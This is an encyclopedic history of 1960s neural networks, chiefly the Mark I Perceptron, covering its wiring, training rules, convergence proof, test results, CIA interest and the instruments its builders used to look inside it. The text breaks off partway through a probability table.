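# Early neural networks of the 1960s and the history of attempts to inspect what artificial networks compute

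## What an artificial neural network is, and why it is hard to read

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. The first designers loosely modelled these elements on nerve cells, or neurons, which gave the networks their name. Some early networks were physical machines with wires and motors, but most today are programs that run on ordinary computers. People use neural networks to classify inputs, to recognise images and speech and, in the language models of the 2020s, to produce text.

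In most of these networks, a training procedure rather than a person sets the strengths of the connections, adjusting them little by little as the network works through examples. Engineers and psychologists built the first machines of this sort in the late 1950s and the 1960s. The best known, the Mark I Perceptron of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, took its input from 400 light sensors. Ever since, people have tried to find out what a given trained network computes and by what steps. This study is now called interpretability, though the concern behind it is older than the name and slightly older than the machines.

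### Units, weights and thresholds

The basic element of a network is the unit. It receives a number of inputs, x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, and multiplies each by a number of its own, the weight of that connection. Then it adds up the products. In the simplest kind of unit the total has to pass a fixed level, the threshold θ, before anything happens. The unit switches on, with an output of 1, when

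w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and otherwise it stays off, with an output of 0. An input with a positive weight helps to switch the unit on, an input with a negative weight helps to keep it off, and a weight of zero takes the input out of the sum altogether. Many later networks use a smooth curve in place of the hard switch, so that a unit's output (its activation) can take values between off and on. The weighted sum is the same.

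A layer is a group of units that take their inputs from the same source and send their outputs to the same destination. In a layered network, signals pass from the input through one or more layers to the output. Training changes the weights and usually the thresholds.

### Networks that a person can read

The threshold rule goes back to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, who wanted to describe nervous systems, not machines. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they assumed that a neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses, or junctions with other neurons, are active at about the same time, but a single active inhibitory synapse stops it. Their scheme has no adjustable weights. A neuron that strongly influences its neighbour has more synapses on it.

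On these assumptions, the firing of a neuron can be treated as a statement that is true or false, and the wiring as logic. In the later notation, a unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1.5 computes the logical function AND, which means it switches on only when both inputs are on. One active input gives a sum of 1, which is below the threshold, and two give 2, which is above it. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the same unit computes OR, because one active input is then enough.

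McCulloch and Pitts proved that one can write a logical expression for any neuron in a network without loops, and can build such a network to match any expression of the right form. To get a neuron's expression from the wiring, one writes it in terms of the neurons that feed it, replaces each of those neurons with its own expression, and continues until only the sense receptors are left.

They demonstrated the method on an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it stays longer. The "heat" neuron should therefore fire if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron should fire if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. Two more neurons between the receptors and the sensations complete the network, and the reason for each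 connection can be explained in a sentence.

### One function, many settings

Even in networks as clear as these, many different wirings can do the same job. McCulloch and Pitts noted that the number of such wirings is infinite for any expression of the kind they used. With numerical weights, a single unit is enough to show this. Suppose training has left a unit with weights of 0.7 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.9.

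| Inputs | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Above 1.5? | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.4 | Above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| only the first on | 1 | no | 0.7 | no |
| only the second on | 1 | no | 0.4 | no |
| both on | 2 | yes | 1.1 | yes |

This unit also computes AND, though that isn't obvious from its weights of 0.7 and 0.4 and its threshold of 0.9. Any two weights will work if the threshold is zero or more, neither weight exceeds it alone, and their sum does. Both inputs are equally necessary here, even though the larger weight makes the first look more important. If the threshold falls to 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the unit switches on whenever the first input is on, regardless of the second. A weight therefore has meaning only in combination with the threshold and the other weights.

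A unit with two inputs, each either on or off, has four possible input patterns, and a short table can list its response to each. With 400 such inputs there are 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 121 digits, so nobody will ever be able to write out the table. Layers add to the difficulty because a unit in the second layer takes its inputs from other units, and we can't say what it responds to without first saying what each of those units responds to.

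### What training changes

Someone who designs the AND unit by hand can explain that the threshold is 1.5 because it must lie between 1 and 2. There is no such reason for the 0.9, because the engineers chose the network's layout, training rule and examples, but not the final numbers. A typical training procedure starts with arbitrary, often random, weights, compares the network's answers with the right ones, and adjusts the weights by a fixed rule to reduce the errors. Backpropagation, the method behind most networks since the 1980s, is one such rule. A great many settings would pass the same test, and the starting values and the order of the examples can affect which one the procedure reaches.

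Anyone with access to the network can print out every weight, but the weights don't come with an explanation in words of what they do. The hand-made network had one because its designer started with a description and chose the weights to fit it.

Turing (1950) anticipated this difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, before anyone had built a perceptron. In the last section, he proposed a way to make a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He thought programming an adult mind directly would be too slow, since it might take about sixty workers fifty years even if none of their work was wasted. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He considered it an important feature of such a machine that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it.

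In the same sentence, Turing allowed that the teacher may still be able to predict, to some extent, what the pupil will do. He expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest late in the machine's education. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and achieve it only with a struggle. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and a pupil whose teacher cannot follow its workings was a counterexample. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) places the remark near the start of the problem. That is fair, though Turing meant it as a point in the learning machine's favour, not as a warning, and he proposed no way of looking inside.

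The teacher of a learning machine can partly predict its behaviour without knowing how it works inside. Elsewhere in the essay, Turing described the opposite situation. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Although he had set it up himself, he believed nobody else could learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. He defied anyone to do so, but reported no attempt by anyone.

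### The sealed box

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated studying a system from the outside as a general problem. He took the problem from electrical engineering, where an engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to work out what he can about its contents. This had sometimes happened literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair.

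Ashby's procedure is to try inputs, record each one with its output, and look for regularities in the record. If the same state under the same input always leads to the same next state, the box behaves like a machine and the experimenter can write out its rule. Ashby argued that everything anyone can learn from the box by this method is a rearrangement of that record. His example is again AND, a circuit that should pass current when, and only when, two relays are both energised. Two contacts in series will do this, but so will an indefinitely large number of other circuits, a result he credited to Claude Shannon, so the behaviour does not determine how the circuit is connected. McCulloch and Pitts had reached the same conclusion about brains thirteen years earlier. They thought it was the psychiatrist's central difficulty, because many possible nerve nets fit any sample of what a patient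 does, and the patient has only one of them.

The owners of a trained network can open it, which was not possible with the bomb-sight. A network is also easier to experiment on than a living pupil. Ashby pointed out that an organism changes as it learns and cannot be returned to its first state. The weights of a network in a computer can be saved and reloaded. People who call a neural network a black box are therefore using Ashby's term loosely. The limit he described applies only to people who can see just the inputs and outputs. Those who can look inside still have difficulty understanding what they find.

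### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that the difficulty of understanding learning machines could be dangerous. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) was the checkers programs that ran on IBM machines. These programs gave weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and revised the weights based on past games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that such techniques deprive the designer and the operator of "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

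Wiener argued that people might understand a machine's behaviour too late, though he accepted that they may be unable, in principle, to build one they could never understand. A machine can act faster than its owners can work out what it is doing, so they may lack the information to know they should switch it off.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes his main argument, that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He did not change his mind in later writing. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the subject neither a myth nor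 a threat to man, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel and Wiener were largely answering different questions. Samuel asked where the machine's moves come from, and he was right that every weight in his program came out of rules he had written. Wiener asked whether anyone can follow the steps, and a person may write all the rules and still be unable to. Turing had already identified the mistake of supposing that someone who sees a fact also sees all its consequences. But Wiener picked a weak example. A person can lose to a program and still understand it, and in a checkers program of this kind, people had chosen the factors and could name them, and anyone could look up the weight of each. His worry fits a network trained on raw sensor readings much better, because nobody has named the factors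 in it.

### Three questions about a network

Much of the later argument over neural networks also comes from conflating three questions: what answers a network gives, how it arrives at them, and what a network of its kind can compute, whatever its weights.

Three questions about a network call for different evidence: what answers it gives, how it gets them, and what networks of its kind can compute. Trying a network on inputs shows what answers it gives, but only for the inputs tried. Correct answers don't show how the network gets them. The unit with weights of 1 and 1 and the unit with weights of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, give the same answers to every possible input. To learn how a network works, someone has to measure or alter its units and then defend a description of what they do. Claims about what a kind of network can compute require proof, because they cover every possible setting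 of the weights.

McCulloch and Pitts showed early on that a network without loops can compute any logical combination of past inputs, provided that the combination is false when all its parts are false. The condition is needed because a neuron with no active input never fires. Such a network can compute "the first input and not the second", for example, but it cannot compute "not the second" alone. The proof shows how to build a network for a given combination, but it does not help someone work out which combination a trained network computes.

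## The Mark I Perceptron and how it learned

The Mark I Perceptron was an electromechanical machine that learned to sort simple images into classes by adjusting 512 weights. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, led the project. He used "perceptron" for a family of theoretical nerve nets, and the Mark I was one physical example. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he described a perceptron as primarily a model of the brain. Engineers could use the principles for pattern recognition, but he wanted to find the physical conditions under which learning and perception arise.

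### From proposal to machine

Rosenblatt set out the idea in a laboratory report of January 1957. He predicted that such machines would eventually form concepts, translate languages, collate military intelligence and solve problems by inductive logic. The laboratory ran the early work as an internal programme, Project PARA (Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton). The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, began to support it in July 1957, as Rosenblatt (1958) reported in the laboratory's magazine. The office also supported a second group at Cornell University in Ithaca from September 1959.

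Before building a machine, the group began simulating perceptrons in the autumn of 1957 on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer. The program went through the connections and units one by one, calculated the signals a physical network would have sent, and computed the response to each image. In the summer of 1958, Rosenblatt expected a working model within a year.

Charles Wightman and Francis Martin did most of the engineering on the Mark I, with help from the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), written under a Navy contract and finished by 15 February 1960, described every switch and circuit an experimenter would need. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory demonstrated the machine to the press on 23 June 1960. The papers from that day, catalogued in SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc.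 MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*, include a schedule, news articles and three short reports, one by Rosenblatt.

### One image through the machine

An operator could show the machine a letter X by placing the letter under floodlights in front of a modified view camera. In place of film, the camera held 400 photoresistors in a 20 by 20 square, whose resistance changed with the light that fell on them. Each one controlled a relay, or electrically operated switch, through an amplifier. If the light was strong enough, the relay closed and that sensory unit put out +24 volts on one line and −24 volts on another. Otherwise it put out nothing. The machine therefore received the letter as a pattern of points that were each either on or off.

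Wires carried this pattern through plugboards to the 512 association units. The upper board supplied the positive voltages and the lower board the negative ones. Each sensory unit had 20 sockets on each board, so it could reach at most 40 association units. An association unit added up its incoming voltages and closed its own relay if the total exceeded a threshold common to all 512. For a threshold level θ, a whole number from 1 to 7, the operator set

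V = 24(θ − 1) + 8 volts.

At level 2 the threshold is 32 volts. A unit with five positive and three negative inputs active receives 48 volts and switches on. With a fourth negative input active, it receives 24 volts and stays off. The extra 8 volts in the formula allowed for small differences between units.

Training never changed this part of the network. The adjustable weights were on the outputs of the association units. Each weight was the voltage, between −11 and +11 volts, that a unit passed on when it was active. This voltage came from a potentiometer, a resistor with a sliding contact that picks off part of a voltage. A small electric motor adjusted it by turning the potentiometer's shaft. The machine stored what it had learned in the positions of the 512 sliding contacts.

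The motors turned their shafts slowly, at about one sixteenth of a revolution per minute at the full feedback voltage of 50 volts. The longest training interval on the control panel was also about a minute, so a single timed presentation could turn a shaft only about 22 degrees. That could still change an answer, because the final stage responded to differences of a few thousandths of a volt.

In that stage, each of eight response units added up the voltages of the active association units wired to it and switched on if the total exceeded its threshold. The experimenter divided the association units among the responses in use, so an experiment with two responses might give each of them 256. For the letter X, the answer was a lit or unlit lamp on the response panel. Operators could follow the signals leading to that answer using other lamps and a plug-in voltmeter.

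### How random the wiring was

Hay and colleagues explain in Appendix A.10 of the manual how the laboratory chose the "random" connections from the sensors to the association units. The experimenters first decided how many positive and negative connections each association unit should have. They could then have wired the boards any way they liked, but they used an IBM 704 program to avoid intentional bias. The program generated a pseudo-random list of connections by a fixed calculation from a starting number, which the operator punched on a card. The laboratory had used 1 in the past.

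The program never connected an association unit to the same sensory unit twice or assigned a sensory unit more connections than there were sockets. With all 512 association units in use, each could have up to 15 positive and 15 negative connections. The printer produced a separate page for each association unit.

Someone then had to plug in thousands of wires by hand. The job was costly and wore out the sockets, so experimenters could not repeat it often. If an earlier mistake had filled all of a sensory unit's sockets, the manual advised using a neighbouring unit, because such errors should also be random. Apart from these mistakes, the laboratory had a full list of each association unit's connections, but there was no reason for any particular connection.

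### Three ways of training

Experiments usually began with a reset. Simply letting the weights decay towards zero left traces of the previous training, because the motors stopped below a certain voltage and the weights kept small residues with the same signs as before. The operator therefore drove all the weights to a negative voltage first, let them decay towards zero, and then let a balancing circuit bring their average to zero. The first two stages took about ten minutes each, and the operator could tell that a stage was over when the motors became inaudible.

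In forced learning, the operator supplied the answer, and the machine's own response to the image was not used. After presenting an image, the operator set each response unit to 1 or 0 by hand and pressed a button that connected the association units to the response units. For a preset time, each response unit fed a voltage back to the motors of its association units that were on. In the usual setting, this raised their weights if the response was 1 and lowered them if it was 0. The operator then disconnected the units and went on to the next image.

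For long experiments, the laboratory automated this procedure with a slide projector. A small hole in each slide let a point of light fall on one photoresistor in the top row, which switched the response units to the right answer. The operator first moved the top row's cables from the ordinary plugboard to a separate circuit so that the association units would not receive the answer along with the picture.

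To correct errors, the operator presented an image, let the machine respond, and looked for response units that were wrong. If the answer was right, the weights stayed the same. For each wrong unit, the operator closed a switch that sent a voltage of the opposite sign to the active association units, which began to shift their weights away from the wrong answer. Every few seconds the operator disconnected and reconnected the units to see whether the answer had changed, and opened the switch to stop the correction once it had.

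In spontaneous learning, the machine responded to each image and then reinforced its own response, right or wrong, without being given the correct answer. Rosenblatt had found in theory that a perceptron that learns this way tends to end up giving the same response to everything. To prevent this, he made the weights decay in proportion to their size. For experiments with several classes, the manual combines this decay with wiring that lets one response unit keep others switched off. One unit can then come to respond to all the members of a class, while the weights feeding the other units decay and leave those units free for the remaining classes.

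### The error-correction rule

The mathematical version of error correction changes the weights in fixed steps instead of running motors. The right answer t is +1 or −1, and the response is the sign of u, the sum of the weights of all the association units that are on. If u has the same sign as t, the weights stay the same. If the sign is wrong or u is zero, the rule adds t to the weight of every unit that is on. Units that are off did not contribute to u, so their weights don't change.

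Two association units are enough to follow the rule by hand. Suppose the output should be +1 when only the first unit is on and −1 whenever the second is on. Both weights start at zero.

| Units on | Right answer | Weights before | Sum u | Correction? | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | +1 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 0 |
| both | −1 | 1, 0 | 1 | yes | 0, −1 |
| second | −1 | 0, −1 | −1 | no | 0, −1 |
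| first | +1 | 0, −1 | 0 | yes | 1, −1 |
| both | −1 | 1, −1 | 0 | yes | 0, −2 |
| second | −1 | 0, −2 | −2 | no | 0, −2 |
| first | +1 | 0, −2 | 0 | yes | 1, −2 |
| both | −1 | 1, −2 | −1 | no | 1, −2 |
| second | −1 | 1, −2 | −2 | no | 1, −2 |

After five corrections the weights are 1 and −2. They also give the right answer the next time the first unit comes up, so they never change again. For a while, corrections for the two cases that involve the first unit cancel each other's changes to the first weight. This ends because every correction for "both" also lowers the second weight, and no correction raises it.

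If some set of weights gives the right answer for every image in the training set, and every image keeps coming back, the convergence theorem guarantees that error correction will reach such a set after a finite number of corrections. The guarantee holds for any starting weights and any order of the images. Rosenblatt conceded that his first published proof, in a laboratory report of 1960, was not rigorous, and he credited later versions partly to H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph and H. Kesten.

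If the weights start at zero, a short argument proves the bound on the number of corrections. Let n be the number of images and M the largest number of association units that any one image switches on. For two images i and j, let hᵢⱼ be the number of association units that respond to both, with a minus sign if the images belong to opposite classes. After cᵢ corrections on each image i, N in total, the sum of the squared weights equals the sum of hᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ over all pairs (i, j).

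This quantity grows by at most M with each correction. A correction changes it by 2tu plus the number of units that are on, and tu is zero or negative whenever the answer was wrong. After N corrections, the quantity is therefore at most NM.

It cannot stay small either. Let α be the smallest value that the same sum can take when the c's are zero or positive and their squares add up to 1. If a separating set of weights exists, all corrections push partly in its direction and cannot cancel out, so α is greater than zero. The sum is then at least α times the sum of the cᵢ², which is at least αN²/n. Putting the two limits together gives

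N ≤ nM/α.

In the worked example, n is 3, M is 2 and α is about 0.38, so the theorem allows at most 15 corrections. The example took five. Rosenblatt thought such bounds were generally poor estimates of the actual number. His own proof is longer because it also covers other starting weights and corrections of varying size.

Forced learning has no such guarantee. In the example, it would raise the first weight whenever the first unit was on alone and lower it whenever both were on. The weight would return to zero at the end of every round, and the machine would give no answer when the first unit was on alone. Rosenblatt's own example showed that forced learning can also fail when one image appears much more often than another. Image 1 should give +1 and switches on units A and C, while image 2 should give −1 and switches on units B and C. If image 1 appears ten times as often, then for every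 showing of image 2, the weight of the shared unit C rises ten steps and falls one, while B's weight falls one. The sum for image 2 rises by 8 each time, so the machine ends up putting it in the wrong class. Error correction avoids this because it stops adjusting the weights for image 1 once the answer is right.

The theorem covers only the images in the training set, and a perceptron that satisfies it may still fail on a new one. It also doesn't specify which weights the machine will reach. Rosenblatt proved that where one solution exists, there is a whole region of them. The theorem's condition can fail, because if there are more images than association units, some way of dividing the images into two classes has no solution. Later in the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which classifications a perceptron cannot make.

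### What the simulations and the machine recognised

The earliest published accuracy figures are predictions that Rosenblatt calculated in 1958. He expected a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, to be right 92 per cent of the time on shapes from the training set and 85 per cent of the time on new ones. He wrote that simulations on the IBM 704 had confirmed the main predictions, but he did not report the simulations' scores.

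Rosenblatt's *Perceptron Simulation Experiments*, published in March 1960, reported scores from the simulations. With 500 association units and 10,000 training images, a simulated perceptron told squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy when the shapes varied only in position and orientation. With 1,000 association units, 60 training images were enough for a perfect score on squares and diamonds that varied only in position. The letters X and E took 20 images if they were rotated by no more than 30 degrees, but when they could appear at any angle, accuracy was 90 per cent after 60 images. E and F are more alike, and accuracy on them was a little over 80 per cent after 60 images, even without rotation. The Mark I had 512 association units, so it can't have produced the results from the runs with 1,000, although some later accounts credit it with all of these results.

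The machine's own results were more modest. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) reported a series of tests, paid for by the Office of Naval Research, in which the Mark I learned from a few examples to respond to one target pattern and was then tested on targets and other patterns. In several tests, the experimenters split the machine into two independent halves and trained each on a different target.

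| Target | Other patterns in the test | Targets detected | Others taken for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross | circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle | cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship on a background of lines or dots | the same backgrounds without the ship | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
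| Aircraft inside a revetment (a protective wall) | aircraft alone, empty revetment, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The Mark I's perfect detection of the letter X means little, because it also took every E and every O for an X. It did better on the shapes, and better still when the experimenters combined its answers for four positions of the same image. In one set of tests, combining the answers cut the false-alarm rate of the half trained on the cross from 27 to 3 per cent. The half trained on the circle gained less and also began to miss circles. Some training on patterns to reject reduced false alarms too. But when Murray superimposed two patterns, the half trained on the cross found it in only 65 per cent of tests with this extra training, compared with 93 per cent without it.

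The machine never received an actual aerial photograph in the ship and aircraft tests, so they are weaker evidence of practical success than they seem. At 20 by 20 points, each either black or white, a photograph became what Murray called an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots. The experimenters instead traced outlines from photographs, filled them in as solid silhouettes, and copied these onto slides. They used the same ship at the same angle every time and varied only its position. There were also only twelve tests of each kind, and even twelve right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of about one in five.

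Murray also tested a regular lattice of dots, meant to resemble a field of storage tanks, which the machine had learned at various angles. It recognised the full lattice in at least 95 per cent of tests at the trained size, but in only 40 per cent when the image was 0.6 times that size. A dense background of lines reduced recognition to 20 per cent.

### The claims of 1958

Newspapers wrote about the perceptron two years before it had a manual. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) cites a *New York Times* article of 13 July 1958 headlined "Electronic Brain Teaches Itself". A newspaper in Tulsa, Oklahoma, announced a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and thought that such headlines had helped turn scientists against his work.

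Rosenblatt was partly to blame, though, for reports that the electronic brain taught itself, because they were close to what the laboratory had published. His 1958 article opened by promising a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He wrote that perceptrons could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands. With a digital computer attached, they might translate speech, and one day they might land aircraft or describe other worlds as robot passengers. He did warn that practical applications would not come soon.

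At the time, the self-teaching machine existed as a theorem, and a program to simulate it had only just started running. All the Mark I scores that Murray published came from training in which people chose the target. By 1962 Rosenblatt was listing the main deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons like the Mark I. They generalised poorly to new images or situations, and they could not analyse a complex scene into simpler parts. The first deficiency seems inconsistent with the 1958 article, which had presented a mathematical proof that the machine could generalise.

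### The CIA and aerial photographs

Finding objects in aerial photographs requires dividing a complex scene into parts. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which the CIA officer Arthur Lundahl directed, had more film from spy planes and satellites than its staff could examine without enormous overtime. In March 1963 Lundahl asked his head of research, John Cain, whether they wanted to support the perceptron. O'Connor, who found the exchange in declassified files, thinks Murray's article had probably caught their interest.

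The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) records what Cain's staff learned at two briefings that month. They heard that the developers now used the perceptron only for the last step, recognition. Other systems were to find each object in the photograph, isolate it and convert it to a standard form. The staff expected the research to take a long time to produce anything they could use, and they were more excited by a newer competing system, the Conflex I. They still recommended supporting the perceptron work, because the Navy could no longer pay for it and its funding would end in June.

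A technical paper in the same file shows how much work the perceptron left to other programs. An IBM 704 program compared each point of a photograph with the points on a square frame around it, and marked it as part of an object if its brightness differed from the frame's average by at least two standard deviations. A frame 16 points wide picked out a group of buildings well. A frame of 8 points broke the buildings into pieces and one of 32 merged them, though only the largest frame found a seaplane ramp in the same picture. The writers thought that existing devices could name the silhouettes once a program had cut them out, but deciding where an object began and ended was harder.

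O'Connor describes a secret effort that lasted from 1963 to 1966. The documents he found are mainly memos, plans and contracts, and he reports no scores from any trial, so we can't judge how well a perceptron did on the CIA's photographs. He is also less reliable on the machine than on the archives. He says the Mark I registered differences in grey and fed an IBM computer, but according to the manual, the sensors were either on or off and the computer only printed wiring lists.

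According to the planning document that Cain signed in June 1963, perceptrons and the systems that came after them seemed to need every image at a standard scale and orientation before they could recognise it. Consistent with this, the machine often missed Murray's lattice once the size changed. In January 1966 the center awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition that left the perceptron out, and O'Connor takes this as the end of the center's perceptron research. In 1967 the Office of Naval Research arranged the transfer of the Mark I from Cornell to the Smithsonian Institution.

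## How the Mark I's builders looked inside it

Rosenblatt's group built the Mark I for experiments, and John Hay, who ran them, needed to see more than the machine's final answers. The cabinets therefore had lamps for the sensors, association units and response units, and meters for quantities the lamps could not show. An operator could use these instruments to follow an image almost all the way through the machine. The main thing they did not show was the weight of each association unit.

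### The lamps and the percentage meter

The door of the sensors' cabinet had a 20 by 20 square of neon lamps, one for each sensor. A lamp lit up when its sensor's relay closed, so the square showed the image as the rest of the machine received it. Hay and colleagues told operators to compare this pattern with the original before an experiment and to adjust the lens if the two differed much. The door also had a matching square of 400 switches below the lamps. An operator could cap the lens and use the switches to enter any pattern point by point.

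The association units sat in groups of eight on printed circuit cards, and neon lights on the front edge of each card showed which units were on. An operator could therefore list every unit that responded to an image.

Eight more lamps showed the outputs of the response units. In one mode, every response unit whose input was above its threshold came on at once. In a delayed mode, the machine started with a high threshold and lowered it, so the response units came on in order from largest input to smallest. The operator could use this order to rank the outputs by strength, but could not measure how strong each one was.

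A meter on the response panel showed what percentage of the 512 association units were on, using a scale of either 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 per cent. Operators controlled this percentage mainly through the units' threshold. One reason to keep it low was that the circuits that kept the average weight at zero were only half as strong as the training voltage, so they could fail when more than half the units were on.

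The second reason had to do with learning. In a note that Rosenblatt published in *Collected Technical Papers, Volume 2* (1963), his colleagues Carl Kesler and George Nagy reported that perceptron designers usually aimed to have less than about 15 per cent of the units respond to an image. If each image switches on a share p of the units, independently of the other images, then a share p of the units that respond to one image will also respond to any other. Training on the first image changes the weights of these shared units, which also affects the response to the second. Two images share half their units at 50 per cent activity, but only a tenth at 10 per cent.

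### The voltmeter

A response lamp showed only whether the total input was above the threshold. The operator could measure the difference with a separate electronic voltmeter cabled to the response panel. Hay and colleagues recommended it "for analytical purposes", because the values a trained machine gave to a set of images contained more information than a count of 1s and 0s.

One switch on the voltmeter selected a response unit and another selected one of two quantities. Let n be the number of association units connected to that response unit, and v₁ to vₙ their weights in volts. Let aᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The two readings are then

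first setting: (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ)/n

second setting: (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n

The first setting gives the sum of the active units' weights divided by the number of all connected units, active or not, so it changes from image to image. The second gives the average weight of all the connected units, which is the same whatever image is in front of the camera. Operators used the second setting to check that the balancing circuits were keeping the average at zero.

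Suppose an experimenter divides the 512 association units equally among the eight responses, so that each has 64. One image switches on units whose weights add up to 12.8 volts, and another switches on units whose weights add up to 0.64 volts. In the first setting, the meter reads 12.8/64 = 0.2 volts for the first image and 0.64/64 = 0.01 volts for the second. The response unit's threshold can be as low as 5 millivolts, so the lamp lights for both images, and a count of correct answers would not show the difference between them. But if a single unit with a weight of 0.7 volts stopped responding to the second image, the total would fall below zero and the lamp would stay dark. Losing one unit could not do this to the first image, because no weight could exceed 11 volts.

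The reading did not show how the total came about. Sixteen active units with weights of 0.8 volts give 12.8 volts, and so do two units at 10 volts together with nine at −0.8 volts. The lamps would show sixteen units on in the first case and eleven in the second, but not that two of the eleven supplied all the positive voltage. The reading also did not show which sensors were responsible, so the operator had to compare the lit sensors with the printed wiring lists to find out.

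The manual gives no procedure for reading one unit's weight, though the instruments would have allowed it. An operator could have used the 400 switches to find two patterns that activated the same association units except for one. If the readings for the two patterns differed by 0.05, that unit's weight was 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 volts. Doing this for the whole machine would have taken hundreds of pairs, and the resulting list probably wouldn't have explained much.

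### Why a single unit explained little

The random wiring was the problem. For example, an association unit might have three positive connections, one negative connection and a threshold of 2, so it would turn on only when its active positive inputs outnumbered its active negative inputs by at least two. The positive connections might come from the sensors at row 3, column 5; row 5, column 17; and row 14, column 6, and the negative one from the sensor at row 9, column 12.

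If the machine is shown horizontal bars four rows thick and vertical bars four columns wide, the unit switches on for any horizontal bar that covers both rows 3 and 5, and for any vertical bar that covers both columns 5 and 6. Two of the possible horizontal bars and three of the vertical ones do so. The unit can be described exactly, but the description is just a list of four points, and nobody chose those points for their relation to bars.

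Rosenblatt studied 10,000 such units, which a program on a Burroughs 220 computer generated at random. Each had five positive and five negative connections and a threshold of 2. The program counted how many of 20 horizontal and 20 vertical bars switched each unit on. Rosenblatt called units that responded equally to both kinds of bar "duds", because they did little to tell the classes apart. Units that responded much more to one kind were useful "discriminators". When he replaced the vertical bars with thicker horizontal ones, which overlapped much more with the original horizontal bars, the units' responses to the two classes became more alike.

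This gives single units a kind of meaning, but only relative to a particular task. A unit that doesn't help tell horizontal bars from vertical ones may help tell two other classes apart. Even a useful unit gives only weak evidence, so the machine has to add up the evidence from many units.

### The genotypic approach

Rosenblatt looked for an explanation in the rules that had produced the wiring. In the preface to his book, dated March 1961, he conceded that the perceptron was not a complete model of the brain but called it "at least, an analyzable model". He usually wanted to analyse a whole class of perceptrons, with the Mark I as one example.

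Rosenblatt distinguished two ways of modelling the brain. In the monotypic approach, theorists choose a function, such as recognising a shape at any size, and design a network to carry it out. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that this was possible for a very wide range of functions. Rosenblatt objected that such designs often needed more precise wiring than brains seem to have, and that one wrong connection could disable some of them. Many different designs would also perform the same function, and a full wiring diagram "frequently misses essentials in a plethora of detail".

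In the genotypic approach, which he preferred, the theorist starts with rules for generating networks and works out what the resulting networks have in common. The rules might fix how many connections each unit has and leave their origins to chance. The name comes from biology, where members of a species share rules of organisation but their nerve cells are not wired identically. On this view, the Mark I's wiring list was one draw from a huge number of possible lists, and a different starting number on the punched card or a few randomly misplaced wires would have produced an equally good machine.

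### The chance that an image switches a unit on

The basic quantity in Rosenblatt's analysis is Q, the probability that an image switches on an association unit wired at random. Suppose each unit has x positive and y negative connections, each from a sensor chosen at random, and the image lights a fraction R of the sensors. The probability that exactly E of the positive connections come from lit sensors is

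P(E) = [x!/(E!(x − E)!)] × Rᴱ(1 − R)ˣ⁻ᴱ

The probability P(I) that I of the negative connections do so has the same form, with y in place of x. The unit switches on when E − I is at least θ, so Q is the sum of P(E) × P(I) over all combinations of E and I that satisfy this condition.

A bar of 4 by 20 points lights 80 of the 400 sensors, so R is 0.2. For units with three positive connections, one negative connection and a threshold of 2, only three combinations are enough:

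| Positive inputs active | Negative inputs active | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.096 × 0.8 = 0.0768 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.008 × 0.8 = 0.0064 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.008 × 0.2 = 0.0016 |

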